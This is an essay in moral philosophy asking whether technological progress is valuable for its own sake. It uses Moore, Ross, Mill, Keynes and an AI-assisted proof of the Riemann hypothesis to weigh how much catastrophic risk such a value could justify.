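# Technological progress as an end in itself, and what follows for accepting catastrophic risk

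## Ends, means and the question about risk

Technological progress is an increase in the know-how of people or their machines. Most people who want it want its benefits, such as longer lives and higher incomes. Some also value it for its own sake. They think a civilization that keeps discovering and building things is better for doing so, even if nobody ends up more comfortable. Both attitudes usually favour the same policies, so which one a person holds matters mainly when progress is dangerous. The current dispute is about advanced AI. Some of the people who want to build it quickly accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of progress, and others accept one for the sake of people now alive.

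Suppose engineers can switch on a technology that will greatly speed up progress if it works and will kill everyone with probability p. If they leave it off, progress continues at its present pace. Ruth wants it on for the cures and income it would bring, while Oscar wants it on because he values progress for its own sake. When p is tiny, both would vote to switch it on, and nobody could tell from their votes that they value progress for different reasons.

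If the same medicines and money came from a warehouse stocked long ago, with no new discovery, Ruth would have everything she asked for and Oscar would have nothing he asked for. A century of brilliant inventions that made nobody healthier or richer would delight Oscar but leave Ruth indifferent. Since they weigh different benefits against the same p, there is no reason to expect them to agree on how large p may get before the switch should stay off.

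### Ends and means

Oscar gives progress terminal value (philosophers more often call this final value), meaning that he values it for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. Ruth gives it instrumental value, meaning that she values it for what it leads to. One person can hold both attitudes, and many people probably do.

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a simple way to identify someone's ends, which is to keep asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and everything earlier in the chain was good because of it. If somebody found a shorter route to that last item, skipping the middle steps would lose nothing of value. Ruth reacts to the warehouse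 in this way.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that the contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value treats two distinctions as one. The first is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means to something else. The second is between the value a thing has because of what it is in itself, which is "intrinsic", and the value it gets from its relations to other things, which is "extrinsic". "Instrumental" belongs to the first distinction, so its opposite is "as an end" rather than "intrinsic".

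Separating the two shows that people can value something as an end even though its value depends on other things. The stock example, from Shelly Kagan, is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Nobody needs it for signing now, and people who treasure it do so for its own sake. Yet they would not care about an identical pen from the same workshop, because this one's value comes from what Lincoln did with it. This is not a contradiction, because "for its own sake" describes where a person's reasons stop, while dependence concerns what else has to be true for those reasons to be good ones. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) explains that Kant thought of happiness in the same way. Everyone wants it as an end, but on his view it is good only when a good will accompanies it.

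If progress has terminal value, it almost has to be a case of this kind, because a step counts as progress only by comparison with what people could do before. A steam engine was an advance in 1712, but the same engine built today would not be. So if people could sensibly value something as an end only when its value lay wholly within itself, Oscar would lose the argument on a trivial point. Korsgaard's distinctions allow him to avoid that objection.

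They also give him a new problem, because conditions can fail. Korsgaard wrote that people value some things, such as luxurious instruments, for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". An enamelled frying pan may be valued for its own sake, but only while there are kitchens. If Oscar values progress on a similar condition, such as that people take part in it or gain from it, then a technology that kills everyone would leave that condition unmet, unless machines that carried on without us could meet it. Oscar should decide early whether he accepts such a condition, since how much risk he can justify depends a good deal on it.

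Not everyone accepts that objects like the pen have value of this kind. On a view such as that of W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher of the early twentieth century, a fact has this value, such as the fact that the frying pan plays a certain role in our lives, and the pan itself is good only through its connection to that fact. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A distinction in value*, argue the reverse, that such facts get any value they have from the things involved. The choice between these views seems to matter little for a frying pan, but it matters somewhat for progress, because if the valuable thing is the fact that people are making progress, then people are already part of what is valuable.

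In amending Korsgaard's account, Langton points out that things can have instrumental value which nobody notices, as penicillin did for thousands of years, and that people can value as an end something that does not deserve it. A miser, for example, loves money for its own sake, though money is good only for what it buys. Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, made a related complaint that Korsgaard defines one of her distinctions by how we value things and the other by what actually has value. Oscar sincerely values progress as an end, but he still needs an argument that progress is worth valuing in that way.

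### Parts of a good life

Something can be part of what a person is ultimately after, rather than a mere means to it or the whole of it. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, but he denied that this makes everything else a mere tool. He wrote of music and health that "besides being means, they are a part of the end." Aristotle has a similar view of *eudaimonia*, roughly the best possible life. On Ackrill's (1980) reading, in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, the main ingredients of such a life are ends in themselves and are also for the sake of the life, because the life consists of them.

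We can tell a means from a part by whether removing it makes the result worse. Scaffolding is a means, because a finished house is no worse without it. Cutting the second act of a play makes the play worse, even if the audience still gets to the ending, so the act is a part.

Someone could think of progress in this way. Curiosity, invention and the sense of getting somewhere would then be part of a good human life, as music is, and a comfortable world with no further discoveries would be missing something. William Frankena's list of things philosophers have thought good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia, includes knowledge, experiences of achievement, and adventure and novelty, but not progress. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) also distinguishes things we ultimately care about from things that add value to something larger. If progress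 adds value to lives, Oscar can honestly say that he wants it for its own sake, but he still has no reason to want it if it would end all the lives it was supposed to improve. Only a stronger view, on which progress matters whatever happens to the people, gives him a reason that Ruth could not share.

### Four things that go by the name of progress

Oscar also has to say what he means by "progress." People use the word for at least four things, and each can happen without the others.

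Economic growth is a rise in the goods and services an economy produces, which economists usually measure per person. If everyone in a country starts working ten more hours a week with the same tools, output per person goes up, even though nobody has learned anything and society is not obviously any better.

Technological progress can occur without lasting growth in income per person. In a farming society, someone might find a better plough by trial and error, and the extra food might soon lead to more children. A few generations later, there would be more people, each as poor as before, and no one would be able to explain why the plough works.

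Scientific knowledge is knowledge of how the world is, not of how to do things. In the 1920s astronomers established that there are galaxies beyond our own, an enormous discovery that gave nobody a new product or right.

Social progress is an improvement in how people treat one another and in the institutions they live under. A standard case is the British abolition of the slave trade, which needed no new machine. It may not have needed much new moral insight either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* discusses Anthony Appiah's argument that people widely believed the trade was wrong long before it ended, and that it ended mainly because of shame and honour.

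The four can even conflict. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that trade brings material progress, but arguably with some moral loss, because it widens inequalities of wealth and status. Gains and losses of such different kinds may have no common measure. Some kinds of progress are also harder to recognise than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) quotes the historian of science George Sarton, who claimed in 1936 that progress has no definite meaning outside science. Later philosophers of science challenged his view that knowledge simply accumulates, so progress is not that easy to recognise even in science.

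Technological progress, as defined at the start, need not make anything better, so a laboratory that works out how to make a deadlier nerve gas has made technological progress. In everyday speech, though, "progress" often just means change for the better. Everyone must be in favour of progress in that sense, and Oscar wins by definition. If he values technological progress in the first sense for its own sake, he has to find something good in the nerve gas research too, however badly the harm outweighs it. He could instead value only the progress that improves lives, but this brings him much closer to Ruth.

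### Catastrophe and break-even risk

A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not civilization recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe, but the some four billion survivors would still have libraries, seeds and tools, and could probably rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that never fell might be an existential catastrophe without killing many people. In the opening example, the technology's failure kills everyone, so it is both a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe.

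If Ruth thinks only of people now alive, she would judge the plague very roughly half as bad as extinction. Oscar, if he looks only at progress, might see the plague as a delay of a century or two, but extinction as the end of progress. Someone who cares about progress for its own sake could therefore be oddly relaxed about billions of deaths and still terrified of extinction.

Most theorists use expected value to compare switching the technology on with leaving it off. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the world on its present course is worth 100, the world with a working technology is worth 125, and a world where everyone is dead is worth 0. If p is 10%, switching on has an expected value of 0.9 × 125 + 0.1 × 0 = 112.5, which is more than 100.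 If p is 30%, the expected value is 87.5, and the engineers should leave the technology off. At 20%, it is exactly 100, so the two options are equal.

That 20% is the break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a gamble is no worse than declining it. It is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. Ruth and Oscar will differ most over the 125, since she bases it on cures and income and he bases it on progress. The 0 is also a choice. A disaster from which civilization recovered would be worth more than 0, so the same prize would justify a larger risk of it.

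Expected value is the standard tool, but people dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of its rivals, lists four difficulties: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four could arise here. If Oscar thought endless progress had unlimited worth, he would have no definite number to use in place of 125. If progress and human lives have no common scale, there may be no break-even risk to find. Nobody has a record of past trials from which to calculate p. And a cautious person might turn down the gamble at 10%, even though its expected value is higher, because the bad outcome is so bad.

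### Whose losses count

The values in the example also depend on who is counted. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or who will exist regardless of the choice being made. Derek Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, described the intuition behind this view as the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone.

On an impersonal view, possible future lives count too, including those our choices bring about or prevent. One outcome can therefore be worse than another even if it is worse for no one.

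For Ruth, the choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views changes how much is at stake. On the person-affecting view, nearly all the loss from extinction is that about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes every good life that would have come later, and there could be vastly more of those.

Oscar's position is more awkward. Suppose progress stopped and nobody was ever worse off for it. Parfit's formula is that what is bad must be bad for someone, so it implies that nothing bad has happened. If Oscar thinks progress matters regardless of what it does for people, he has to reject the formula. He can keep it if he instead treats progress as part of a good life, because the end of progress would then be a loss to the people who might have shared in it. Rejecting the formula does not commit him to counting possible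 future lives. He might care a great deal whether discovery continues for another million years and hardly at all how many people are around to enjoy it.

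## What in progress could be valuable in itself

Oscar still has to argue that people are right to value progress for its own sake. He needs to identify something in it that would be good even if progress never cured a disease or raised anyone's income. He could name economic growth, the grandeur of the process, the knowledge people gain, the difficult things they achieve, or simply the fact that things keep getting better.

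### Moore's isolation test

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for such claims in *Principia Ethica* (1903), which is to imagine a universe containing only the thing in question and ask whether that universe would be good. In his later book *Ethics*, quoted in the blog post *British Ethical Theorists 0015* (2019), he wrote that an intrinsically good thing would be good "even if it existed quite alone". Money fails the test because a universe containing only banknotes has nothing good in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that the test is useful because a thing that exists alone has no relations to other things, so we cannot mistakenly give it credit for them.

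The test is awkward to apply to progress, because a steam engine alone in a universe is not an advance on anything. Oscar can avoid this problem by imagining an otherwise empty universe that contains a whole history, including the engine and the pumps that came before it. He is then also judging how the later machines compare with the earlier ones.

Another difficulty comes from Moore's "principle of organic unities", according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His main example is a person admiring something beautiful. The admiration has moderate value by itself, and the beauty has little or none, but admiring a beautiful thing that really exists is worth a good deal more than the sum of the two. The extra value belongs to the combination. So something that fails the isolation test can still add a lot of value to a whole.

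To be fair to Oscar, then, we should test each candidate twice. We first imagine it existing alone. We then add it to a world where conscious people already live, keep their pleasure and comfort fixed, and ask whether the world is any better.

### More output

The best argument for valuing economic output is that it is the broadest available measure of what a civilization can do. Someone who admires human power over nature might therefore want output to grow, regardless of what people buy with the money.

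An economy of unconscious machines that doubled every year would be about a billion times its original size after thirty years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a society of this kind, full of technological marvels but with nobody conscious to benefit from them, and calls it a Disneyland with no children. He is discussing a future in which, as *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) summarises it, billions or trillions of probably digital agents compete for a bare living. Such competition rewards whatever produces the most, and a machine that enjoys nothing might produce as much as one that enjoys its existence.

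It is hard to find anything good in this economy, or even to say what its growth amounts to. Economists add up output using prices, which normally reflect what people want. The machines could still trade and keep accounts, but the total output would consist of goods such as steel for building machines that make more steel.

Output has no value in itself, even in a world with people in it. Suppose a robot factory on the far side of the Moon makes sofas that nobody will ever sit on, and life on Earth goes on exactly as before. The factory raises total output without making the world better.

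In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.5), Aristotle considers the kinds of life that people take to be best. He quickly dismisses the life of money-making because people want wealth only for the sake of something else. He was writing about individuals, but his argument does not depend on that.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen starts from Aristotle's remark that wealth is merely useful for the sake of something else. Sen holds that economic growth matters because it can expand people's freedom to live in ways they have reason to value, such as avoiding an early death, learning to read or taking part in politics. He adds that growth does not reliably expand this freedom. People in the Indian state of Kerala, for example, lived longer than people in several much richer places. Sen attributed this largely to public spending on health and schooling.

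On Sen's view, options count even when people do not use them. A person who fasts eats as little as a person who starves, but she is better off because she could have eaten. More output could therefore be worth having even if it made nobody more comfortable, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks growth is only about consumption. The argument does not help Oscar, though, because the options still have to belong to somebody, and Ruth can also want growth for the sake of people's options.

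### The grandeur of growth

Oscar might answer that the machine economy would at least be magnificent. *Economic Growth Isn't Just Ethical. It's Sublime*, which the economist Eli Dourado wrote for the online magazine Cato Unbound in 2019, is the best-known praise of growth in this spirit. It describes the history of the Earth as that of a rock that came to life under the Sun's radiation. Single cells, sex, the Cambrian explosion of species, language, farming and industry follow one another at ever shorter intervals. The industrial era has so far lasted only about a thousandth of the time modern humans have existed. "Don't you want to see what comes next?" Dourado asks.

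Ruth could accept Dourado's reason for praising growth. Responding to Tyler Cowen's case for growth, he agrees that it is fundamental to human well-being. He also suspects that people's aesthetic tastes covertly shape their ethics. If more people found growth beautiful, more would support it, and people would live better. So the essay recommends admiring growth because the admiration would be useful. Still, Dourado's own admiration seems sincere, and it may have a value that his stated argument leaves out.

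Moore tried a similar case. He asked readers to imagine a beautiful world with mountains, rivers and sunsets but no minds, and to compare it with an ugly one. He thought the beautiful world was better even though nobody would ever see either of them. Many of his early readers disagreed, and Moore himself soon weakened the claim. Later in the same book he said that beauty alone has at most a little value, and by the time of *Ethics* he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness. When the inventor of the test changes his mind about his own leading example, it would be unwise to rest much on anyone's feeling that an unwitnessed economic boom is splendid. (Effective accelerationism, a movement for speeding up technology, tries to get a similar conclusion from physics instead.)

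Grandeur has a stronger claim to value when there are people to appreciate it. People who understand and admire the history they belong to plausibly have something good that people who ignore it lack. This is Moore's c again, which requires an admirer. Dourado's reasons for wanting faster growth fit this, because he hopes that people will live to see more of that history.

Things other than progress can have grandeur too, however. The story includes the extinction of most dinosaurs, and Dourado wonders whether humanity is only the material from which artificial life will start. A spectator could also find that thrilling. Edmund Burke observed in his 1757 treatise on the sublime that danger delights us only at a certain distance, and nobody on Earth would have that distance from a technology that kills everyone.

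### Knowledge that nobody has

Knowledge has stronger support. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed four things as good in themselves: virtue, pleasure, the distribution of pleasure according to virtue, and knowledge. To defend including knowledge, he compared two universes with equal amounts of the other three goods, where the people in one understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that theirs was the better universe.

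In *Principia Ethica*, Moore gave knowledge little or no value of its own and treated it as an ingredient in the appreciation of beauty, though he may have reversed this view in *Ethics*. Ross's comparison is still persuasive, because most people would rather their grandchildren understood the stars, even if it made them no happier.

Ross was comparing people who understand with people who do not, but we can also imagine a discovery that nobody will ever use or understand. An automatic laboratory works out a correct theory of some obscure particle, prints it in a notation that no one can read, seals it in a vault and shuts down. The facts about the particle already existed, so the world has gained only a stack of marked paper. If a physicist later broke into the vault, came to understand the theory and died without telling anyone, it would be much easier to believe that something good had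 happened. The good seems to lie in her understanding, and the printout is only a means to it.

This case has become less fanciful. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an unreleased version in ordinary prose runs to some 60,000 pages. Ten days after the announcement, *After the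 heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reported that no human had read all the code, and quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

So people learned *that* the hypothesis is true, which nearly all mathematicians had assumed for decades, without learning *why*. Ross would have given them some credit for this knowledge, but he ranked knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts, and people had hoped to learn a principle. In an interview that Williams quotes, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between two old kinds.

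De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and want to reserve the ideal of proof for arguments that people can share and understand. They point out that readers of a traditional proof do not have to take anyone's word for the result, since in principle each of them can work through it alone. Redefining proof this way seems unnecessary, because the theorem is settled and "proof" is the ordinary word for what settles a theorem. But they are right that people do not yet have the understanding that a proof usually brings. Andrew Blumberg, a Columbia mathematician quoted on a different AI result in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, asks whether we would care if Moses came down the mountain with a tablet reading "Cancer can be cured." We probably would care a little, since doctors would know not to give up, but that would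 make the tablet useful, not valuable in itself.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) helps to explain why the Riemann case feels so odd. Mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training successors. For centuries an advance towards one goal usually brought advances towards the rest, so nobody had to ask which one mattered. AI can now pursue one without the others, which amounts to Moore's test in practice. Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: a proof is found, checked, clearly explained, absorbed by other mathematicians, and finally made part of the standard theory. In late November the Riemann proof had completed the first two. Tao thinks the last stage is the most valuable, and he quotes William Thurston's remark that mathematicians should judge their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand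 and think more clearly".

The gap may well be temporary. Five days after the announcement there was already a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay prompted by an earlier AI result in fluid dynamics, reports the view of the mathematicians Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers that understanding will still come, but after the proof instead of before it. If they are right, people will eventually have all the knowledge a human proof would have given them.

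### Difficult achievement

Even so, something would be missing, because no human being would have worked it out. Many people think doing difficult things is good in itself, and perfectionism is one theory of why. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that the best life develops human nature to a high degree. He takes that nature to include our bodies, our capacity to form beliefs for reasons, which knowledge develops, and our capacity to act on plans, which achievement develops. On his view, an achievement counts for more when its goal extends over a longer time and many smaller goals serve it, so building a cathedral counts for more than buttoning a shirt.

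Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a more exact account. An achievement has a process and a product. The process must be difficult, which for Bradford means it takes a lot of effort, and the person must bring about the product competently, with some grasp of what she is doing. The value comes largely from exercising the will and reason, so an achievement can be valuable even when its product is worthless, as when someone wins a hard game.

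To test this, imagine two societies with the same science, medicine and pleasures. One worked everything out over centuries, while the other found it in a vanished people's library and memorized it. If the first society has something good that the second lacks, it is achievement. It is natural to think the first does have something more, though the case is less clear than Ross's.

The Riemann proof separates human achievement from new knowledge more cleanly. Alpöge guided the approach, but by his own account "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". On Bradford's definition he can claim credit only as far as his own effort and understanding went, so the proof settled the question with comparatively little human achievement. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has spent more than a decade on a proof without AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz,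 2026) describes it as a 940-page manuscript that Masullo himself regards as far from ready. If he managed to repair it, people would learn of no new theorem, since they already know that this one is true. It would still be one of the great human achievements in mathematics, and it might also explain why the theorem holds.

Moore did not think achievement had this value. His highest goods were love and the enjoyment of beauty, which his friend John Maynard Keynes remarked were "not associated with action or achievement or with consequence". Pointless effort raises another doubt. If a man uses tweezers to move a beach from one side of a bay to the other, he has done something extremely difficult, and Bradford's theory implies that his effort has some value, but many people would say it has none. Perhaps we admire effort mainly because it usually gets something done, and keep admiring it out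 of habit when it doesn't. A more moderate view is that effort and a worthwhile goal form an organic unity, so that effort adds value when the goal is worthwhile.

Whichever view is right, achievement is hard for Oscar to rely on, because technological progress makes things easier. A helicopter can now carry people up mountains that once took weeks to climb, but its passengers achieve very little by reaching the top. New technology also creates new challenges, but nothing guarantees that these will always make up for the ones it removes.

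### Whether a rising history beats a flat one

So far Oscar has named things that come along with progress. He might instead say that improvement is good in itself, and that a history in which well-being rises is better than one in which it stays flat, even if the total is the same.

Philosophers have defended a similar claim about single lives. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares a life that begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that goes from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. Even if every moment in one life is matched by an equally good or bad moment in the other, most people think the improving life is better. Dorsey (2015) calls this the shape of a life hypothesis and notes that many philosophers find it plausible enough to refute the idea that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments.

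People who think the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments suspect that the totals are not really equal, perhaps because we silently assume that success at fifty feels better than success at five. Velleman doubts this, because people explain their preference for a life that improves by talking about its direction, not the intensity of its pleasures.

Michael Slote had offered a similar case, of a politician who gains power late after years out of office and another who has great early success and then loses office for good. Slote concluded that goods count for more when they come later. Velleman thinks this gets the reason wrong. A man offered ten good years in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, will probably not mind which he gets. He starts to care when he learns that the good years will bring a long struggle to a successful end, or that they will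 come before a collapse, because later events change what earlier ones meant. An election victory makes years of campaigning worthwhile in a way that a lottery win bringing the same comfort would not.

Suppose a civilization's average well-being over five centuries is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one history, and 3 in every century in another, with the same number of people alive throughout. Both histories add up to 15. If the shape of a civilization's history matters as the shape of a life does, the first history is better.

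Velleman's politician both suffers and enjoys the later victory, but different people live in the different centuries of a history. A peasant in the first century of the rising history gets a 1, when she would have had a 3 in the flat history. The 5 goes to strangers four hundred years later, and it is hard to see how that makes up for her loss.

Velleman's discussion of animals is a problem for Oscar. Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and so cannot care about the order in which good and bad things happen to it. He concludes that no sequence of moments is better *for the cow* than any other. A civilization, considered apart from its members, does not seem to have a point of view from which it could care either. If Velleman is right about the cow, a rising history cannot be better for civilization than a flat one. Oscar could still call the rising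 history better without being better for anyone, but he could not use Velleman's argument to support this, because that argument was about what is good for a person. He would be relying on a bare intuition about numbers, which is more open to the suspicion of cheating, because it is hard to keep in mind that the flat history is at least as good on average and that the rising one is not guaranteed to reach 6.

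A better way to connect individual lives to history is that people can care about the history they belong to and work for things they will not live to see. Velleman allows in a footnote that events after someone's death may affect the value of her life, since her life story may not end when she does. If so, a campaigner against smallpox who died in 1950 may have had a better life because the disease was gone by 1980. Improvement would then add value to the lives of people who had worked or hoped for it. This view is plausible, but it means that modern dentistry adds nothing to the life of a peasant who never worked or hoped for it.

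Philosophers also disagree about whether the slope is what matters in a life. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, argues that well-being at the very end of a life counts for more than well-being at other times. This would favour the improving life for its ending rather than for the improvement itself. *Well-Being and Time* mentions that Sen prefers well-being to be equal at the different moments of a life, which would favour the flat history.

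### The view that only experience counts

A hedonist would disagree with Oscar about what is good in itself. Hedonists think only pleasant experience is, and that progress is good when it brings more of it. Henry Sidgwick, the leading hedonist of Moore's youth, argued that a world without consciousness, and more specifically without pleasure, would have no value, and concluded that pleasure must be the only ultimate good.

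The cases so far seem to support hedonism. The machine economy, the unseen spectacle and the sealed vault all looked worthless, and none of them contained anyone who could enjoy anything. Hedonism explains this with a single principle, whereas Ross needs a list of goods.

Moore replied that the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true, because pleasure could be necessary for anything to be good without being the only thing that adds value. If people already enjoy their lives, understanding or love might make those lives better still, just as yeast can improve a loaf although nobody would want to eat yeast on its own.

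He also argued that a life of intense pleasure based on illusions would not be the best life. Suppose a laboratory director, out of kindness, feeds the researchers false results, so that they celebrate a breakthrough every week and retire delighted without ever finding out. A hedonist has to say that their lives went as well as those of real discoverers who were equally happy, which is difficult to accept.

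The hedonist can answer that we dislike illusions because they usually harm us eventually, and that we carry the dislike into a story where they do no harm. Some evidence suggests that such intuitions are unreliable. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, and many said they would stay in it. Attachment to a familiar life may explain part of what people say about these cases. But choosing to stay with the family one knows, even a simulated one, is different from thinking that false physics is as good to have as true physics. The case that understanding is valuable in itself still looks stronger than the case against it, but not by enough for Oscar to stop worrying about hedonism.

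### Progress itself, or something it contains

Even if Oscar is right that understanding, achievement and the appreciation of great things are good in themselves, a civilization could have plenty of all three without making any progress. It might have finished its science a thousand years ago and invented nothing for centuries. Every child would still learn the science afresh, and some would spend years coming to see why the Riemann hypothesis is true. People would still climb mountains without helicopters, write difficult music and read history with awe.

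Progress contains these goods and often increases them, but people could have them without it, so they are not progress itself. Improvement as such comes closest, but the argument for valuing it in itself loses most of its force when applied to a civilization rather than a single life.

Still, nobody in the finished civilization learns anything that no one knew before. A student who proves an old theorem on her own may work as hard as its discoverer and understand it just as well, but she has not added to human knowledge. If adding to knowledge is a special kind of achievement, only a civilization that is still making progress can offer it. Hurka's theory gives this some support, because a scientific tradition that pursues the same questions for centuries has about the longest-range goals that people ever share, and in the finished civilization such a tradition has nothing left to pursue.

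This is probably the best version of Oscar's view. He values people finding things out for the first time, and that requires progress as a race requires a finishing line. It is hard to say how much being first adds. McBurnett quotes Tao's advice that mathematicians should put less emphasis on who solves a problem first and more on digesting the solution, which suggests that being first matters less than understanding. The view also requires discoverers, so Oscar has to accept the condition that somebody, human or machine, is there to understand what they find.

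## How a means comes to be treated as an end

Oscar may have come to value progress without ever arguing himself into it. People often start by wanting something for what it brings and end up wanting it for itself, without noticing the change. Whole societies may have gone through the same change with economic growth, which politicians often pursue as if it were an end, although more output has no value in itself. Knowing how an attitude arose helps us work out whether somebody who demands growth wants it for itself or for reasons that could stop applying, though it does not tell us whether the attitude is a good one.

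### From money to the love of money

Mill used money to explain how a means comes to be treated as an end. He thought money in itself is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. A child might first want coins because they buy sweets. After enough trips to the shop, the child associates the coins with the pleasure of the sweets and comes to enjoy having them. Decades later, the same person may want little that money can buy and still enjoy watching their bank balance rise. Mill observed that the desire to possess money often keeps growing while the desires it once helped satisfy fade.

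Mill thought life would be "a poor thing" if people could not come to enjoy what at first only served their needs. In his view, the miser's money has become part of the miser's happiness. Critics have objected that money cannot literally be part of anyone's happiness, and that Mill should have said this only of the miser's pleasure in owning it. The same correction applies to progress. If Oscar came to love progress in this way, Ruth can count his enjoyment as another benefit of it, but his enjoyment gives neither of them a reason to think progress is good when nobody is there to enjoy it.

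Mill approved of wanting money, power or fame only up to the point where it does more harm than good to the general happiness. He thought that only the love of virtue should grow as strong as possible, because the other loves can make a person harmful to his neighbours. The love of progress seems to belong with the love of money and fame, since it is usually useful and occasionally dangerous. Mill added that pursuing something out of habit does not show that it is good in itself.

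In *The Philosophy of Money*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel treated money as the extreme case of a common tendency to let value spread between connected things. A whole family shares in one member's disgrace, and a great poet's feeble verses get more admiration than they deserve. In the same way, the value of a goal spreads to whatever leads to it.

Simmel thought this was extremely useful. The more attention people give to a distant purpose, the less they have for the job in front of them. A chemist purifying a compound for a malaria drug will probably do better work if she cares about the purity of this batch than if she keeps picturing the patients. So the best way to reach a goal is often to treat the next step as if it were the goal. As technology becomes more complicated, more steps separate the work from its purpose, and more people spend their lives on steps whose purpose nobody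 around them questions.

Money is the extreme case of a means treated as an end, because it helps people get nearly anything and has no other use. The more things it can buy, the more easily people value it for its own sake. Economic growth is much the same for a country. Extra output can go towards hospitals, holidays or an army, so people who disagree about all of these can still agree on wanting more output.

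### Jam tomorrow

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that in a hundred years people in advancing countries would be four to eight times as well off. If they avoided major wars and large increases in population, they would have more or less solved the problem of making a living. He wondered what would then become of the habits that had made them rich. He called the main one "purposiveness", caring more about the remote results of an action than about the action itself or its immediate effects. In his example, a purposive man loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and the kittens' kittens rather than the kittens.

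Keynes illustrated this with a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*. A professor owes his tailor £2,000, and the bill doubles every year it goes unpaid. When the tailor asks for his money, the professor suggests waiting another year to make it £4,000, and the tailor agrees. Each decision to wait looks sensible, but if the tailor always waits, he will die unpaid.

Unlike Mill's miser, who enjoys his gold today, the tailor wants money only for what it would buy, as far as we know. But he never reaches a year in which collecting it looks better than waiting. A society could likewise keep putting off the benefits of growth without anyone thinking that growth is good in itself.

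Keynes called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Yet he wanted people to keep honouring avarice and usury as "our gods for a little longer still", because he thought only these could lead them out of poverty. This advice was risky because, if Mill and Simmel are right, people who spend a century pretending that accumulation is the goal may well come to believe it.

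The century is nearly over, and people in rich countries still want more. Marglin's *What if There Were No Ecological Limits to Growth?* cites a 2005 survey in which the investment firm PNC Advisors asked several hundred wealthy people how much money they would need to feel financially secure. Those with between half a million and a million dollars said $2.4 million. Those with at least $5 million said $10.4 million, and those with at least $10 million gave a median of $18.1 million. These people sound like the tailor, but the survey is weak evidence that they love money for itself, because it asked about security, and richer people usually have more expensive lives.

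Marglin also discusses explanations by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, who say that people compare themselves with their neighbours, get used to what they have, and overlook the extra work and stress that come with a higher income. These explanations don't require anyone to value money as an end. Marglin finds them incomplete, partly because people in richer countries spend more and more on things like health care, which they are unlikely to buy to impress their neighbours. So some of the demand for growth is still for things people need.

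### GDP as a target

A statistic can bring about the same change in a government. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total market value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Governments want people to live better, but that is hard to measure. GDP figures come out every quarter and usually rise when people are living better, so officials watch GDP, politicians promise to raise it, and voters judge them by it. Robertson, in *The Growth Problem*, calls the result "goal displacement". People come to see growth as the end and distrust anything that might restrain it.

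GDP was never a perfect guide. Robertson points out that spending on lung cancer treatment and industrial accidents adds to it. If two neighbours pay each other to mind their children instead of each minding their own, GDP goes up, although the children get the same care. Turning a measure into a target usually makes such faults worse, because people find ways to raise the number without improving what it was meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

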